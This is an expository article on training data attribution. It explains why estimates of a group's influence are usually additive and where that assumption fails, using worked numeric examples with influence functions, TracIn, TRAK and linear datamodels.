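# Group influence and the additivity assumption in training data attribution

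## What group influence measures

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on its training examples, and in particular how the model would have behaved without some of them. Most methods estimate the effect of removing one example at a time and give each example a score. Many users want to know the effect of removing a group of examples, such as every document from one publisher, and this is usually estimated by adding up the members' scores.

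People ask about groups because training data tends to arrive in groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, give the examples of analysts who suspect that one experimental batch has skewed a model, projects that want to divide credit among crowdworkers (people paid online to write or label examples), and parties that pool their data and do not want any one user to sway the result. They also study labelling functions, which are hand-written rules that attach labels to large amounts of raw text. These groups can be large. In one dataset they study, a single crowdworker wrote 35,000 of about 393,000 examples. Data owners also have reasons to ask about groups. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, mention fair payment of data providers. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026),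 in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, mention machine unlearning, or making a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data.

### From a training run to a removal effect

A model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, written together as θ. Each training example i has a loss ℓ_i(θ), which is large when a model with parameters θ does badly on that example. Training on a set D of n examples means looking for the parameters that make the summed loss as small as possible:

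L(θ) = ℓ_1(θ) + ℓ_2(θ) + … + ℓ_n(θ)

θ(D) denotes the parameters that this search finds. Many training objectives also add a penalty on large parameters to the sum, and this term remains when examples are removed.

The gradient g_i is the list of slopes of example i's loss at θ(D), one slope per parameter. At the minimum, the n gradients add up to zero. Removing an example takes its gradient out of the sum, and the parameters shift until the remaining gradients add up to zero again. How far they shift depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ(D), which describes the curvature of the summed loss. A small shift is enough in a steeply curved direction, but in a nearly flat direction the parameters may have to move much further.

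Shifts in parameters rarely interest anyone for their own sake. The target, f, is the quantity whose change one wants to explain, for instance the loss on one test example, the average loss on a test set, or the probability that the model gives to a certain answer. The removal effect of a group S is the value of the target after retraining without S, minus its value for the model trained on everything:

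Δ(S) = f(θ(D∖S)) − f(θ(D))

Here D∖S is the training data without S. When f is a loss, a positive Δ(S) means that removing the group raised the loss, so the group had been helping. Koh and colleagues and Heo and colleagues subtract in this order. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.

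Training a neural network twice on the same data can produce different models, because the random starting point and the order of the examples both affect the outcome. The definition doesn't account for this variation, which can easily hide a small removal effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, therefore recommend repeating each retraining and averaging the results. They say that estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models. For neural networks, Δ(S) is best read as a difference between averages.

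### A function on sets

Δ gives a number to every subset of the training data, and n examples have 2^n subsets. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) made this view standard in the field by treating the outcome of training as a function of a string of zeros and ones, where each digit marks whether one example was present. CIFAR-10, a common image-recognition dataset, has 50,000 training images, so the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of that dataset, which covered almost none of the subsets.

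An additive function on sets is a far smaller object. If the removal effect of every group equalled the sum of its members' removal effects, then n numbers would fix all 2^n values. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, show how special that case is. Every function on subsets, they prove, has exactly one expansion into a constant, a term for each single unit, a term for each pair, each triple, and so on up to all the units at once. Applied to removal effects, where the constant is zero because removing nothing changes nothing, the expansion is

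Δ(S) = (single effects of the members of S) + (terms for pairs in S) + (terms for triples in S) + …

In one experiment, the training data is divided into 24 blocks. That gives 24 single effects and 16,777,191 terms for pairs, triples and larger combinations, and Δ is additive only if all of the combination terms are zero. The definition doesn't require this, because each value of Δ comes from a separate training run on a different dataset, and the definition doesn't constrain how the runs relate to each other.

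Additivity is attractive mostly for practical reasons. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that many methods adopt additive scores to avoid a computationally intensive search, because the highest-scoring group of size M is then the M examples with the highest scores.

### Redundancy and complementarity

For two groups S and T with no members in common, the interaction is the part of their joint removal effect that their separate effects leave unexplained:

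interaction = Δ(S∪T) − Δ(S) − Δ(T)

Suppose two news reports in the training data both give the score of last night's football match, and no other document does. The target is the model's error on the question "What was the score?", equal to 0 if the model answers correctly and 1 otherwise. The reports are redundant because the model can learn the score from either one. Now suppose one web page names the mayor of a town, another says where that person was born, and the question is where the town's mayor was born. These pages are complementary because the model needs both to answer. In general, adding redundant examples together improves the target by less than the sum of their separate improvements, and adding complementary examples together improves it by more.

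If the model learns exactly what its documents contain, the changes in error are as follows.

| Change to the training data | Two reports of one score | Two halves of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first document only | 0 | +1 |
| Remove the second document only | 0 | +1 |
| Sum of the two removals | 0 | +2 |
| Remove both | +1 | +1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |
| Start with neither, add the first only | −1 | 0 |
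| Start with neither, add the second only | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two additions | −2 | 0 |
| Start with neither, add both | −1 | −1 |

Removing either football report alone changes nothing, so the sum of single removals is zero even though the answer depends wholly on the pair. Adding either report first brings the full improvement, so the sum of single additions is twice what the pair can deliver, which is the familiar pattern of diminishing returns. The errors are reversed for the mayor's pages, where the sum of single removals overstates the pair's effect and the sum of single additions understates it.

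The direction of the error flips between removing documents and adding them back. Let a and b be the effects of removing each of two documents alone, and let c be their interaction. Removing both changes the target by a + b + c. Putting both back changes it by −(a + b + c), while putting back only the first changes it by −(a + c) and only the second by −(b + c). The separate additions therefore sum to −(a + b + 2c), and the joint addition equals that sum plus c. The correction is +c in both cases, but the effects it corrects have opposite signs. If c is positive and the documents are helpful, removing both does more damage than the two single removals combined, and adding both back brings less benefit than the two single additions combined.

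*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) computes pairwise interaction as the same double difference and interprets a positive value as complementarity, because higher values of its function are better. When the target is an error or a loss, lower is better, so a positive value indicates redundancy instead.

Measuring interactions between pairs is also not enough. If three reports give the football score, removing any two changes nothing, so every pair has an interaction of zero, but removing all three leaves the model unable to give the score. The whole effect is in the interaction term for the triple. With ten reports, it would be in the term for all ten, and no study of pairs within the full dataset would find it. Heidari and colleagues built a test that includes both complementary and redundant data. A question in the test asks a model to chain three steps of arithmetic, such as starting from 2 and adding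 4, then 7, then 3 to get 16. Blocks of training data that teach different steps are complementary, and blocks that teach the same step are redundant. The team trained a separate small network from scratch on each subset of blocks it sampled.

In ordinary classification, near-duplicates are probably the most common source of redundancy. Heo and colleagues derive a rule from their second-order estimate of group effects, which has a closed form for simple two-class models. Under this rule, two similar examples are redundant if they share a label and complementary if they don't. For example, a second photograph of the same husky adds little to the first, but a photograph of a wolf that looks much like the husky helps determine the boundary between the classes, and it helps more when the husky is also in the training set.

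If payment were based on the removal effect of each document alone, the two football reporters would both get nothing, and the owners of the mayor's pages would each claim the full value of the same answer.

### Coherent groups and the choice of target

Redundancy matters most for coherent groups, whose members resemble one another or share a source. Koh and colleagues describe the typical case as a cluster of examples where removing one barely changes the model, because similar examples remain, but removing the whole cluster changes it a lot. Removing a random sample of the same size usually leaves behind examples similar to those removed. Most groups that people want to ask about, such as one author's books or one worker's labels, are coherent.

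The size of an interaction depends on the target as well as on the data. Saunshi and colleagues consider a test example that the model gets right only if it has seen enough closely related training examples. They model the probability of the correct answer as an S-shaped function of the fraction of related examples present. Suppose there are ten related examples, the curve's midpoint is at five, and each example shifts the log-odds of the correct answer by 2. With all ten present, the probability is 0.99995. Removing one lowers it by about 0.0003, so the sum of five such effects is about 0.0015. But removing five together lowers the probability to 0.5, a change more than three hundred times as large as the sum. In the limiting case where the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the halfway mark, they prove that the gap between the group's effect and the sum of individual effects can grow exponentially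 with the size of the deleted group.

If the target is instead the log-odds, each removal lowers it by 2 and removing five lowers it by 10, so the effect is perfectly additive even though the model and data are the same. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why Ilyas and colleagues, who fitted a similar margin instead of a probability, found that simple sums predicted it so well. The S-curve is a stylised assumption that real networks need not follow. Still, the example is a good reason to distrust any claim that a dataset is additive if no target is specified.

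### Three quantities that share a name

Terms like "the influence of the group" can refer to three different quantities. The first is the actual removal effect, Δ(S), which requires one retraining without the whole group. The second is the sum of the exact effects of removing each member alone, which requires one retraining per member. The third is the sum of the members' first-order influences. A first-order influence estimates the effect of removing an example by extrapolating linearly from the effect of reducing its weight in the training loss by a tiny amount. It requires no retraining because it uses only derivatives at the parameters that training has already found.

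The three differ even in a very simple model. Suppose training estimates one number from ten measurements by minimising the squared error, so that θ(D) is their average. Eight measurements are 0 and two are 10, so the average is 2. The target is the estimate itself.

- Removing both 10s brings the average to 0, so the actual effect is −2.
- Removing one 10 brings it to 10/9, a change of −0.89, and two such changes sum to −1.78.
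- Reducing the weight of one 10 by a tiny amount lowers the average by 0.8 times that amount. Extended to full removal this gives −0.8, and the two influences sum to −1.6.

The gap between −2 and −1.78 is the interaction. The gap between −1.78 and −1.6 comes from approximating each example's effect separately with a straight line. A perfect method for single examples would close only the second gap.

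In most papers, "group influence" means the sum of first-order influences. Koh and colleagues use "influence" for the first-order prediction and "actual effect" for the result of retraining. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) likewise call the summed estimate standard group influence, and they explain that it is additive because the same inverse-curvature matrix multiplies every member's gradient. Heo and colleagues state that additivity results from the approximation and that the retraining effect is not additive. But Hammoudeh and Lowd use the term for the actual combined effect and mark estimates with a hat, and Saunshi and colleagues use it for the actual effect averaged over random training sets.

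The shared name causes confusion. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that the influence of a coherent group often exceeds the sum of its members' influences, and their formula compares the actual effect with exact single effects. For this they cite Koh and colleagues, who compared the actual effect with first-order influences, so part of the shortfall in that comparison may come from the straight-line extrapolation rather than from interaction. The inequality also doesn't hold for every group of related documents. In the example of the mayor's pages, the members' effects sum to 2, but the group's effect is 1.

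Even as an estimate, the sum of individual influences discards information. Choi and colleagues note that a total near zero may mean that every member matters little, or that large helpful and harmful contributions have cancelled. The estimate is also additive only when the target is the same for every group. Koh and colleagues study a target that changes with the group, the total loss on the removed examples themselves, and even first-order influence is not additive for it.

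## Why first-order influence adds up

First-order influence extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny cut in weight to the effect of full removal. For any dataset, the estimate for a group equals the sum of the estimates for its members.

### From weights to a formula

Let the members of S have weight 1 − t, while every other example keeps a weight of 1. Writing Σ_S for a sum over the members of S, the training objective becomes

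L(θ) − t Σ_S ℓ_i(θ)

Let θ_t be the parameters that minimise it. At t = 0 these are the original parameters, θ(D), and at t = 1 they are the retrained ones, θ(D∖S). Because θ_t is a minimum, the slope of the objective there is zero:

∇L(θ_t) − t Σ_S ∇ℓ_i(θ_t) = 0

This equation holds for every t, so its left-hand side never changes as t grows. Differentiating with respect to t gives

[∇²L(θ_t) − t Σ_S ∇²ℓ_i(θ_t)] × dθ_t/dt − Σ_S ∇ℓ_i(θ_t) = 0

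The square bracket holds the curvature of the training loss at the current weights. At t = 0 it is simply the Hessian H, and the gradients are the g_i of the trained model. Solving for the rate of change at that point gives

dθ_t/dt at t = 0  =  H⁻¹ Σ_S g_i

Here H⁻¹ converts the imbalance among the gradients into a movement of the parameters.

Two approximations turn this rate into an estimate of Δ(S). The parameter linearisation treats the rate at t = 0 as if it held all the way to t = 1:

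θ(D∖S) − θ(D) ≈ H⁻¹ Σ_S g_i

In reality both the curvature and the gradients change along the way. The target linearisation then treats f as a straight line in the parameters, with slopes ∇f measured at θ(D):

Δ(S) ≈ ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_S g_i

Papers write this formula in different ways. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, minimise the average loss instead of the sum and define influence as the effect of adding weight. Their formula therefore has a minus sign, and they multiply it by −1/n to estimate the effect of removing a point. The result is the same, because dividing the loss by n makes the inverse Hessian n times larger.

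For a group of two examples, the formula expands to

∇fᵀ H⁻¹ (g_1 + g_2) = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g_1 + ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ g_2

Each term on the right is the influence of one example alone. The expansion works because ∇f and H⁻¹ both come from the model trained on the full dataset, so they are the same for every example in the group, regardless of which other examples are removed. Because the influences simply add, the estimated interaction between any two groups is exactly zero. For example, two copies of one web page get the same total as two unrelated pages with the same individual scores.

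If either linearisation were dropped, the influences of individual examples would no longer add up to the group's influence. Using the exact retrained parameters with a linearised target would let examples interact through the changing curvature of the training loss. If the parameter shift were linearised but the target were exact, they would interact through the curvature of f. Some targets have no such curvature, including one that Koh and colleagues study, the score a linear model computes for a test example before turning it into a probability. This score is linear in the parameters, so all the error in its estimated change comes from linearising the parameter shift.

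### The mean of ten numbers

Averaging ten numbers also shows what determines the size of the error. This time the mean is 5, two of the numbers are 10, and each number x_i has loss ½(θ − x_i)². The gradient for each 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, and each example contributes a curvature of 1, so H = 10. The target is θ itself, so its linearisation is exact.

| Effect of removing both 10s | Calculation | Change in the mean |
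|---|---|---|
| Actual removal effect | 30/8 − 5 | −1.25 |
| Sum of the two exact single removals | 2 × (40/9 − 5) | −1.11 |
| Sum of the two first-order influences | 2 × (−5/10) | −1.00 |

The same calculation works for any group. Suppose k of n numbers leave, and let G be the sum of their gradients. The mean actually moves by G/(n − k), the exact single removals add up to G/(n − 1), and the first-order influences add up to G/n. Dividing the last of these by the actual change gives

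(n − k)/n = 1 − α

where α is the fraction of the data removed. The first-order estimate is 99% of the truth when 1% of the data leaves and 50% of the truth when half of it leaves. The missing factor is the curvature that the group takes with it. After the removal only n − k examples hold the mean in place, and dividing by that number, as a Newton step estimate does, gives the exact answer for this model.

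In a large dataset, knowing each member's effect exactly would hardly improve the estimate of the group's effect. When 2,000 of 10,000 numbers are removed, the first-order sum recovers 80% of the actual change. Summing the exact single-removal effects, which would take 2,000 retrainings, recovers 80.01%, because almost all of the error comes from interactions among the removed numbers.

When data is added instead of removed, the bias reverses and the first-order estimate is too large. Adding two more 10s to the original ten values raises the mean by 0.83, but the first-order estimate is 1.00 because it ignores the curvature that the new points add. Koh and colleagues say that in larger models, too, influence tends to overestimate the effect of adding a group where it underestimates the effect of removing one.

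The other linearisation fails with a different target. Suppose f is the squared error ½(θ − 5)² on a test point whose value is 5. The model predicts this point perfectly, so ∇f is zero and every training example has a first-order influence of zero. Removing the two 10s still moves the mean to 3.75 and raises the test loss by 0.78. Even with the exact parameter shift, the estimate would be zero, because the shift is multiplied by a slope of zero.

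### What the derivation requires

The derivation differentiates the loss twice, divides by the Hessian and starts from a minimum. Each of these steps can fail in practice.

A loss with corners has no second derivative at the corners. Koh and Liang tested influence on such a loss using a support vector machine, a classifier whose hinge loss is a straight slope that turns abruptly flat. When they set the derivatives at the corner to zero, influence considerably overestimated the effects of removing single examples. They then kept the trained model but calculated influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose to 0.95 on the 100 most influential examples.

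An invertible Hessian means that the loss curves in every direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, the remaining data don't determine the parameters along it, and H⁻¹ doesn't exist. A penalty on large parameters solves this for convex models, whose loss never curves downwards. Neural networks often have flat or downward-curving directions even with a penalty, so practitioners usually add a small constant to the diagonal of H, a step called damping. The damped estimate is still additive because every member of the group shares the same damped matrix, but it describes a slightly different training objective.

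The evidence on incomplete training is mixed. Koh and Liang trained a small image-recognition network for 500,000 steps without reaching a minimum. With damping, the predicted and actual effects of removing single images had a correlation of 0.86. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) tested a model that clusters genes by their activity over time. Some standard optimisers stopped at points where the gradient was still fairly large, and the approximation worked poorly there. Matching retraining well required a more precise optimiser. These results don't necessarily conflict. Koh and Liang show that stopping near a minimum shifts the influence on the parameters by roughly the same amount for every example, which would barely change a correlation across examples.

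### What counts as a small change

Even when all of these requirements hold, the linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and the number of examples removed is a poor measure of how large a change is.

If the 10,000 numbers in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 1, removing a random 2,000 typically moves the mean by about 0.005, and the first-order estimate is off by about 0.001. If the 2,000 removed numbers instead each lie one standard deviation above the mean, the mean moves by 0.25 and the estimate is off by 0.05, fifty times as much. All n gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so the gradients of a large random sample mostly cancel, while those of a coherent group point the same way and add up.

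The relative error is still 20% in both cases. In a convex model, no example contributes negative curvature, so curvature can't cancel across examples the way gradients can. Removing a random fifth of the data therefore removes about a fifth of the curvature, even if it barely moves the parameters. Whether removing a random group counts as a "small change" depends on whether one cares about absolute or relative error.

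Giordano and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the idea of a small change precise. It uses the sum of the removed examples' gradients, divided by n, and the same quantity for their second derivatives. If both have a total size of at most δ at every parameter value the model allows, and δ is below a threshold, then the error in the estimated parameters is at most a constant times δ². For a group of fixed size, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n as the dataset grows, and at least as fast as 1/n² if individual gradients stay bounded. The guarantee is weaker for a group that makes up a fixed share of the data, because δ then stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

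The constants in the theorem depend on the flattest direction of the loss, which makes small coherent groups a problem. Suppose a linear model has a weight β for a rare word that appears in only nine documents. Each document has the loss ½(β − 1)², which pulls β towards 1, and a penalty of ½β² pulls it towards 0. Training gives β = 0.9. Even if these are only nine documents in a million, removing them has the following effects.

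- Removing all nine takes β from 0.9 to 0, a change of −0.9.
- Removing one takes β to 8/9, and nine such changes add up to −0.1.
- Each first-order influence is −0.1/10 = −0.01, and the nine add up to −0.09.

The first-order sum is only a tenth of the actual effect, even though the group is a negligible fraction of the data, because nearly all the curvature in the direction of β came from the group. Giordano and colleagues' theorem offers no guarantee here, because adding unrelated documents to the dataset flattens the average loss in that direction, which shrinks the permitted δ.

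Rubinstein and Hopkins compare random groups with the worst possible ones in a more realistic model, logistic regression with d normally distributed features. They assume that d and the group size k are both far smaller than √n. When k is larger than d, they bound the error of the first-order parameter estimate by about k^(3/2) d^(1/2)/n² for an average random group and k²/n² for the worst group, ignoring logarithmic factors. The worst-case bound is larger by a factor of √(k/d), or about ten when the group has 100 examples per feature. This model doesn't cover rare words, because when features are normally distributed, every direction is well represented in the other examples.

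### A target that changes with the group

The exception to additivity is self-loss, the total loss on the removed examples, which Koh and colleagues use as a target. In symbols, it is

f_S(θ) = Σ_S ℓ_i(θ)

and its slope is the sum of the group's gradients, Σ_S g_i. Putting this into the formula gives

(Σ_S g_i)ᵀ H⁻¹ (Σ_S g_i)

Multiplying out the two sums gives a term for every pair of examples in the group. The slope of the target now depends on the group, so adding an example changes the contributions of all the others.

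In the mean example, each 10 has a self-influence of (−5)²/10 = 2.5. The two together have a self-influence of (−10)²/10 = 10, which is twice the sum of their separate values. When two examples have opposite gradients, their self-influence as a group is less than the sum. If one of the other eight numbers is 0, its gradient is +5 and its self-influence is also 2.5, but the self-influence of a 10 and the 0 together is zero. This is correct, because removing both leaves the mean at 5.

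Self-loss matters because of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by leaving out some examples, retraining, and measuring the loss on the examples left out. Koh and Liang also use the self-influence of single examples to look for wrong labels. They flipped the labels of a random tenth of the emails in a spam dataset, then checked emails in order of self-influence. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than checking them at random or in order of training loss. For groups, though, each new self-loss needs its own calculation. Influence is additive again if the target uses the same list of examples for every group.

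### From single observations to any group

Statisticians worked out these ideas decades before machine learning adopted them. Richard von Mises studied related expansions in the 1940s. In a 1972 memorandum at Bell Labs, Louis Jaeckel described the "infinitesimal jackknife". The ordinary jackknife refits a model with one observation missing at a time, while Jaeckel's version changes the observation's weight by a tiny amount instead of removing it. Frank Hampel used the same kind of derivative in his 1974 paper on the influence curve to study how sensitive an estimate is to unusual data. Dennis Cook followed in 1977 with a method for finding influential observations in linear regression.

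Datasets were small at the time. Koh and Liang mention a 1980 study by Cook and Sanford Weisberg with 24 observations and 10 parameters, a size at which one can often calculate removal effects exactly. Koh and Liang applied influence to a digit classifier with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, and found that it closely matched the effects of removing single images. They left open the question of how groups affect a model, such as all the patients from one hospital. Hampel and co-authors had been more optimistic in a 1986 textbook, writing that "bold extrapolations" to large changes are often still useful, as Koh and colleagues report.

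At modern sizes, the main attraction of the formula is its cost. Calculating and inverting H directly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters, which is out of the question for a large network. But a fixed target needs only one vector,

s = H⁻¹ ∇f

and the influence of example i is then the product sᵀg_i. Koh and Liang approximate s by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, which they can do without ever writing the whole matrix down. For a single example, each multiplication costs about as much as calculating a gradient. After that, n products give every example a score, and the estimate for any of the 2^n possible groups is a matter of adding up stored numbers. A change of target requires a new s, but a change of group doesn't.

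Giordano and colleagues report that their gene model, which has about 39,000 parameters, took about 42 seconds to train and that calculating its Hessian took about 360 seconds. Inverting the Hessian took almost no time because most of its entries were zero, and each further estimate was nearly instantaneous. Retraining for every set of omitted time points took up to ten times as long as the approximation. With only a few sets to check and the simplest version of the model, retraining took about as long as the approximation, so the time saved depends on making many estimates from one model. A Newton step estimate loses much of this advantage because it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group.

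Additivity also makes it easy to search for influential groups. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) lists additivity as a goal alongside accuracy and speed, partly for this reason. A dataset of 1,000 examples contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, far too many to score one by one. With additive scores, a group's total is the sum of its members' scores, so no group of ten has a higher total than the ten highest-scoring examples. This group has the largest predicted effect, but removing a different group might actually change the model more.

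## Other attribution methods that sum over a group

Many methods that don't use a Hessian also score a group by adding up its members' scores. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) observe in *TRAK* that the vast majority of attribution methods do this. They write that some methods assume additivity explicitly, while influence functions assume it implicitly by relying on a first-order approximation. What the sum estimates depends on how the method derives it, and some of these sums don't estimate the effect of removing data.

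### Adding up training steps

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a method called TracIn. It follows a single training run and tracks how the loss on a test example changes whenever the run uses a given training example. Let θ_t now stand for the parameters after t steps, and suppose step t uses example i alone, with step size η_t:

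θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

If the target f is the test loss, the step from θ_t to θ_{t+1} lowers it by f(θ_t) − f(θ_{t+1}). The idealised TracIn score of example i is the sum of these drops over every step that used i. Since each step uses exactly one example, the scores of all the training examples add up to exactly f(θ_0) − f(θ_T), the total drop in test loss over training.

Real training runs use minibatches, which means that each step averages the gradients of several examples. Pruthi and colleagues see no obvious way to divide the exact drop among the members of a batch, but a first-order approximation does divide it. For a batch of b examples,

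drop in f ≈ (1/b) Σ_batch η_t ∇f(θ_t)ᵀ ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

and each member gets its own term. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual drops had a correlation of 0.978. Replaying every step would be impractical, so the version people use adds up the same products at a few saved checkpoints, c:

TracIn(i) = Σ_c η_c ∇f(θ_c)ᵀ ∇ℓ_i(θ_c)

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) extends this to a whole dataset by summing the products over all of its examples and all test examples.

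These scores divide up the change in test loss during one run, which is different from predicting the result of another run. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and the training data consists of three copies of an example with loss ½(θ − 1)². The test example is a fourth copy. With a step size of ½, each step halves the distance to 1, so one pass through the data takes θ to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, then 0.031, then 0.008. The three copies get idealised scores of 0.375, 0.094 and 0.023, even though they differ only in their order. The first two scores add up to 0.469. But a run without those two copies would take one step and end with a test loss of 0.125, so the effect of removing them is 0.117, a quarter of the sum.

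The checkpoint version gives all three copies the same score because it evaluates every example at the same saved parameters. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement on the idealised definition. They also argue that removal is the wrong test when a dataset contains copies, because removing one example at a time misses the copies' combined effect. TracIn gives each copy credit, but a user can't use that credit to predict what would happen without some of the copies.

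### Replacing the network with a linear model

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduce, does estimate removal effects. Its target is the log-odds of the correct answer, which it approximates as a linear function of the parameters:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ(D)) + ∇fᵀ(θ − θ(D))

Park and colleagues apply the same approximation to the log-odds of every training example. This turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels or words. A large network has far too many parameters for this to be practical, so they multiply each gradient by a random matrix that compresses it while roughly preserving the products between gradients. Let φ be the compressed gradient for the test example, φ_i the one for training example i, and Φ the matrix whose rows are the φ_i. For a single trained model, the estimated removal effect is

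Δ(S) ≈ −Σ_S φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i (1 − p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on training example i. Examples that the model already gets right with near certainty therefore have scores near zero. The minus sign appears because TRAK's scores measure what an example contributes, and removal takes the contribution away.

As in ordinary influence, the group score is a sum because the same matrix multiplies every member's gradient. Park and colleagues point out that their single-model formula also follows from influence functions under a common approximation to the Hessian. They started from a more exact formula for removing one example, which corrects each score for the example's own contribution to the curvature, but they dropped the correction because it made little difference in their experiments. Keeping it would have improved the estimates for some single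 examples, but each example's contribution to a group estimate would still not have depended on which others were removed with it.

TRAK averages its scores over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and then shrinks small scores to zero. Park and colleagues use subsets partly to handle duplicated examples better. An example may seem unimportant in a model trained on all of its copies but matter more in a model trained on fewer of them. After averaging, each example still has a single score, and a group's score is still the sum of its members' scores.

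### Fitting a sum to retrained models

A linear datamodel starts from the sum and uses regression to find the numbers that go into it. For a random subset A of the training data, Ilyas and colleagues predict the target as

f(θ(A)) ≈ w_0 + Σ_A w_i

They train m models on random subsets A_1 to A_m and choose the weights that minimise

(1/m) Σ_k [w_0 + Σ_{A_k} w_i − f(θ(A_k))]² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

The last term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, in line with the expectation that most training examples have no bearing on a given prediction. To predict a removal effect, one subtracts the prediction for D from the prediction for D∖S. Everything outside the group cancels, which leaves

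Δ(S) ≈ −Σ_S w_i

This method uses no gradients or Hessian and doesn't require training to reach a minimum, but it does require retraining many models. Each model trained on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so 300,000 of them took about 59 days of processor time. Ilyas and colleagues predict the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. On new random halves of the data, the predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with margins averaged over 100 retrained models. That correlation pools thousands of test images, so it partly reflects some images being easier than others, but the relationship also held for the individual images they plotted.

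First-order influence and a linear datamodel can therefore give the same group different totals even when both methods work perfectly. Influence is the slope of the target at the model trained on the full dataset, so it describes small changes to that dataset well but may fail for large ones. A datamodel weight is closer to an average slope over many random subsets. If those subsets are half the size of the full dataset, the datamodel describes typical subsets of that size well but may fail for subsets that contain nearly all the data.

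Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, use a similar regression for language models, for which retraining hundreds of thousands of times is out of the question. They state additivity as their first assumption. In the sign convention for removal effects, it says that every subset A satisfies

Δ(A) ≈ −Σ_A w_i

Given K subsets, let y_k be the response to subset k, with its sign chosen so that helpful examples have the same sign throughout, and let M be a table of zeros and ones that records which examples belong to which subset. The assumption then becomes y ≈ Mw. In their largest experiment there are about 11.4 million examples and only 1,000 subsets, so countless different sets of scores would fit the responses equally well. To choose among them, Dagli and colleagues assume that few examples matter for any one prediction, and minimise

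½‖y − Mw‖² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

If the scores are additive and only k of the n scores differ from zero, they can provably be recovered exactly from a number of measurements proportional to k log(n/k), given a suitable choice of subsets. For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, k log(n/k) is about 617. The result does not apply when additivity fails, as it does for duplicates.

Dagli and colleagues produce the responses without retraining. For each subset, they learn a small "steering operator", which adjusts a frozen model's output according to its internal activations. One part of the training objective makes the operator improve predictions on the subset's examples, to imitate training on that subset. The additivity assumption, however, is about removing a subset. If effects were exactly additive, training on a subset and removing it would give the same scores, but for redundant data the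 scores differ. Another part of the objective penalises responses that no set of additive scores can fit. The steered responses are therefore additive partly by design, so a good fit between y and Mw is weak evidence that retraining effects are additive too.

### What a linear fit leaves out

Saunshi and colleagues work out exactly what a linear datamodel learns, using harmonic analysis, a way of splitting a function into uncorrelated parts. They suppose that each training example enters a random training set independently with probability p. Let x_i be 1 if example i is present and 0 if it isn't, and define

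u_i = (x_i − p) / √(p(1 − p))

so that u_i has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Much like the earlier expansion of removal effects into single effects, pairs and larger combinations, any function of the training set is a weighted sum of a constant, the u_i and their products. The number of factors in a term is its degree. Over random training sets, any two different terms are uncorrelated.

A linear function contains only a constant and terms of degree one. The other terms of the true function are uncorrelated with these, so no choice of weights can capture any part of them. The best linear fit therefore keeps the true function's constant and degree-one terms, and its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the remaining terms. The weight w_i is the average change in the target when example i is added to a random selection of the other examples.

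Take two duplicates, either of which is enough for an output of 1. With neither, the output is 0. The function is

f = x_1 + x_2 − x_1 x_2

Adding one copy changes the output only if the other copy is absent, which happens with probability 1 − p, so both weights are 1 − p. If p = ½, the best linear fit is

¼ + ½x_1 + ½x_2

This predicts 0.25 with no copies, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, when the true outputs are 0, 1 and 1. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the output is 3/16, so the fit leaves a third of it unexplained. For other values of p, the unexplained share is p/(2 − p).

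The next table uses these weights to predict the effects of removals from the full dataset. It includes the Shapley values, which average each copy's contribution over the two orders in which the copies can be added. The copy added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has a value of ½.

| Source of the scores | Score of each copy | Predicted effect of removing one | Predicted effect of removing both |
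|---|---|---|---|
| Actual removal effects | – | 0 | −1 |
| Exact single removals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Linear fit, p = 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Linear fit, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Linear fit, p = 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

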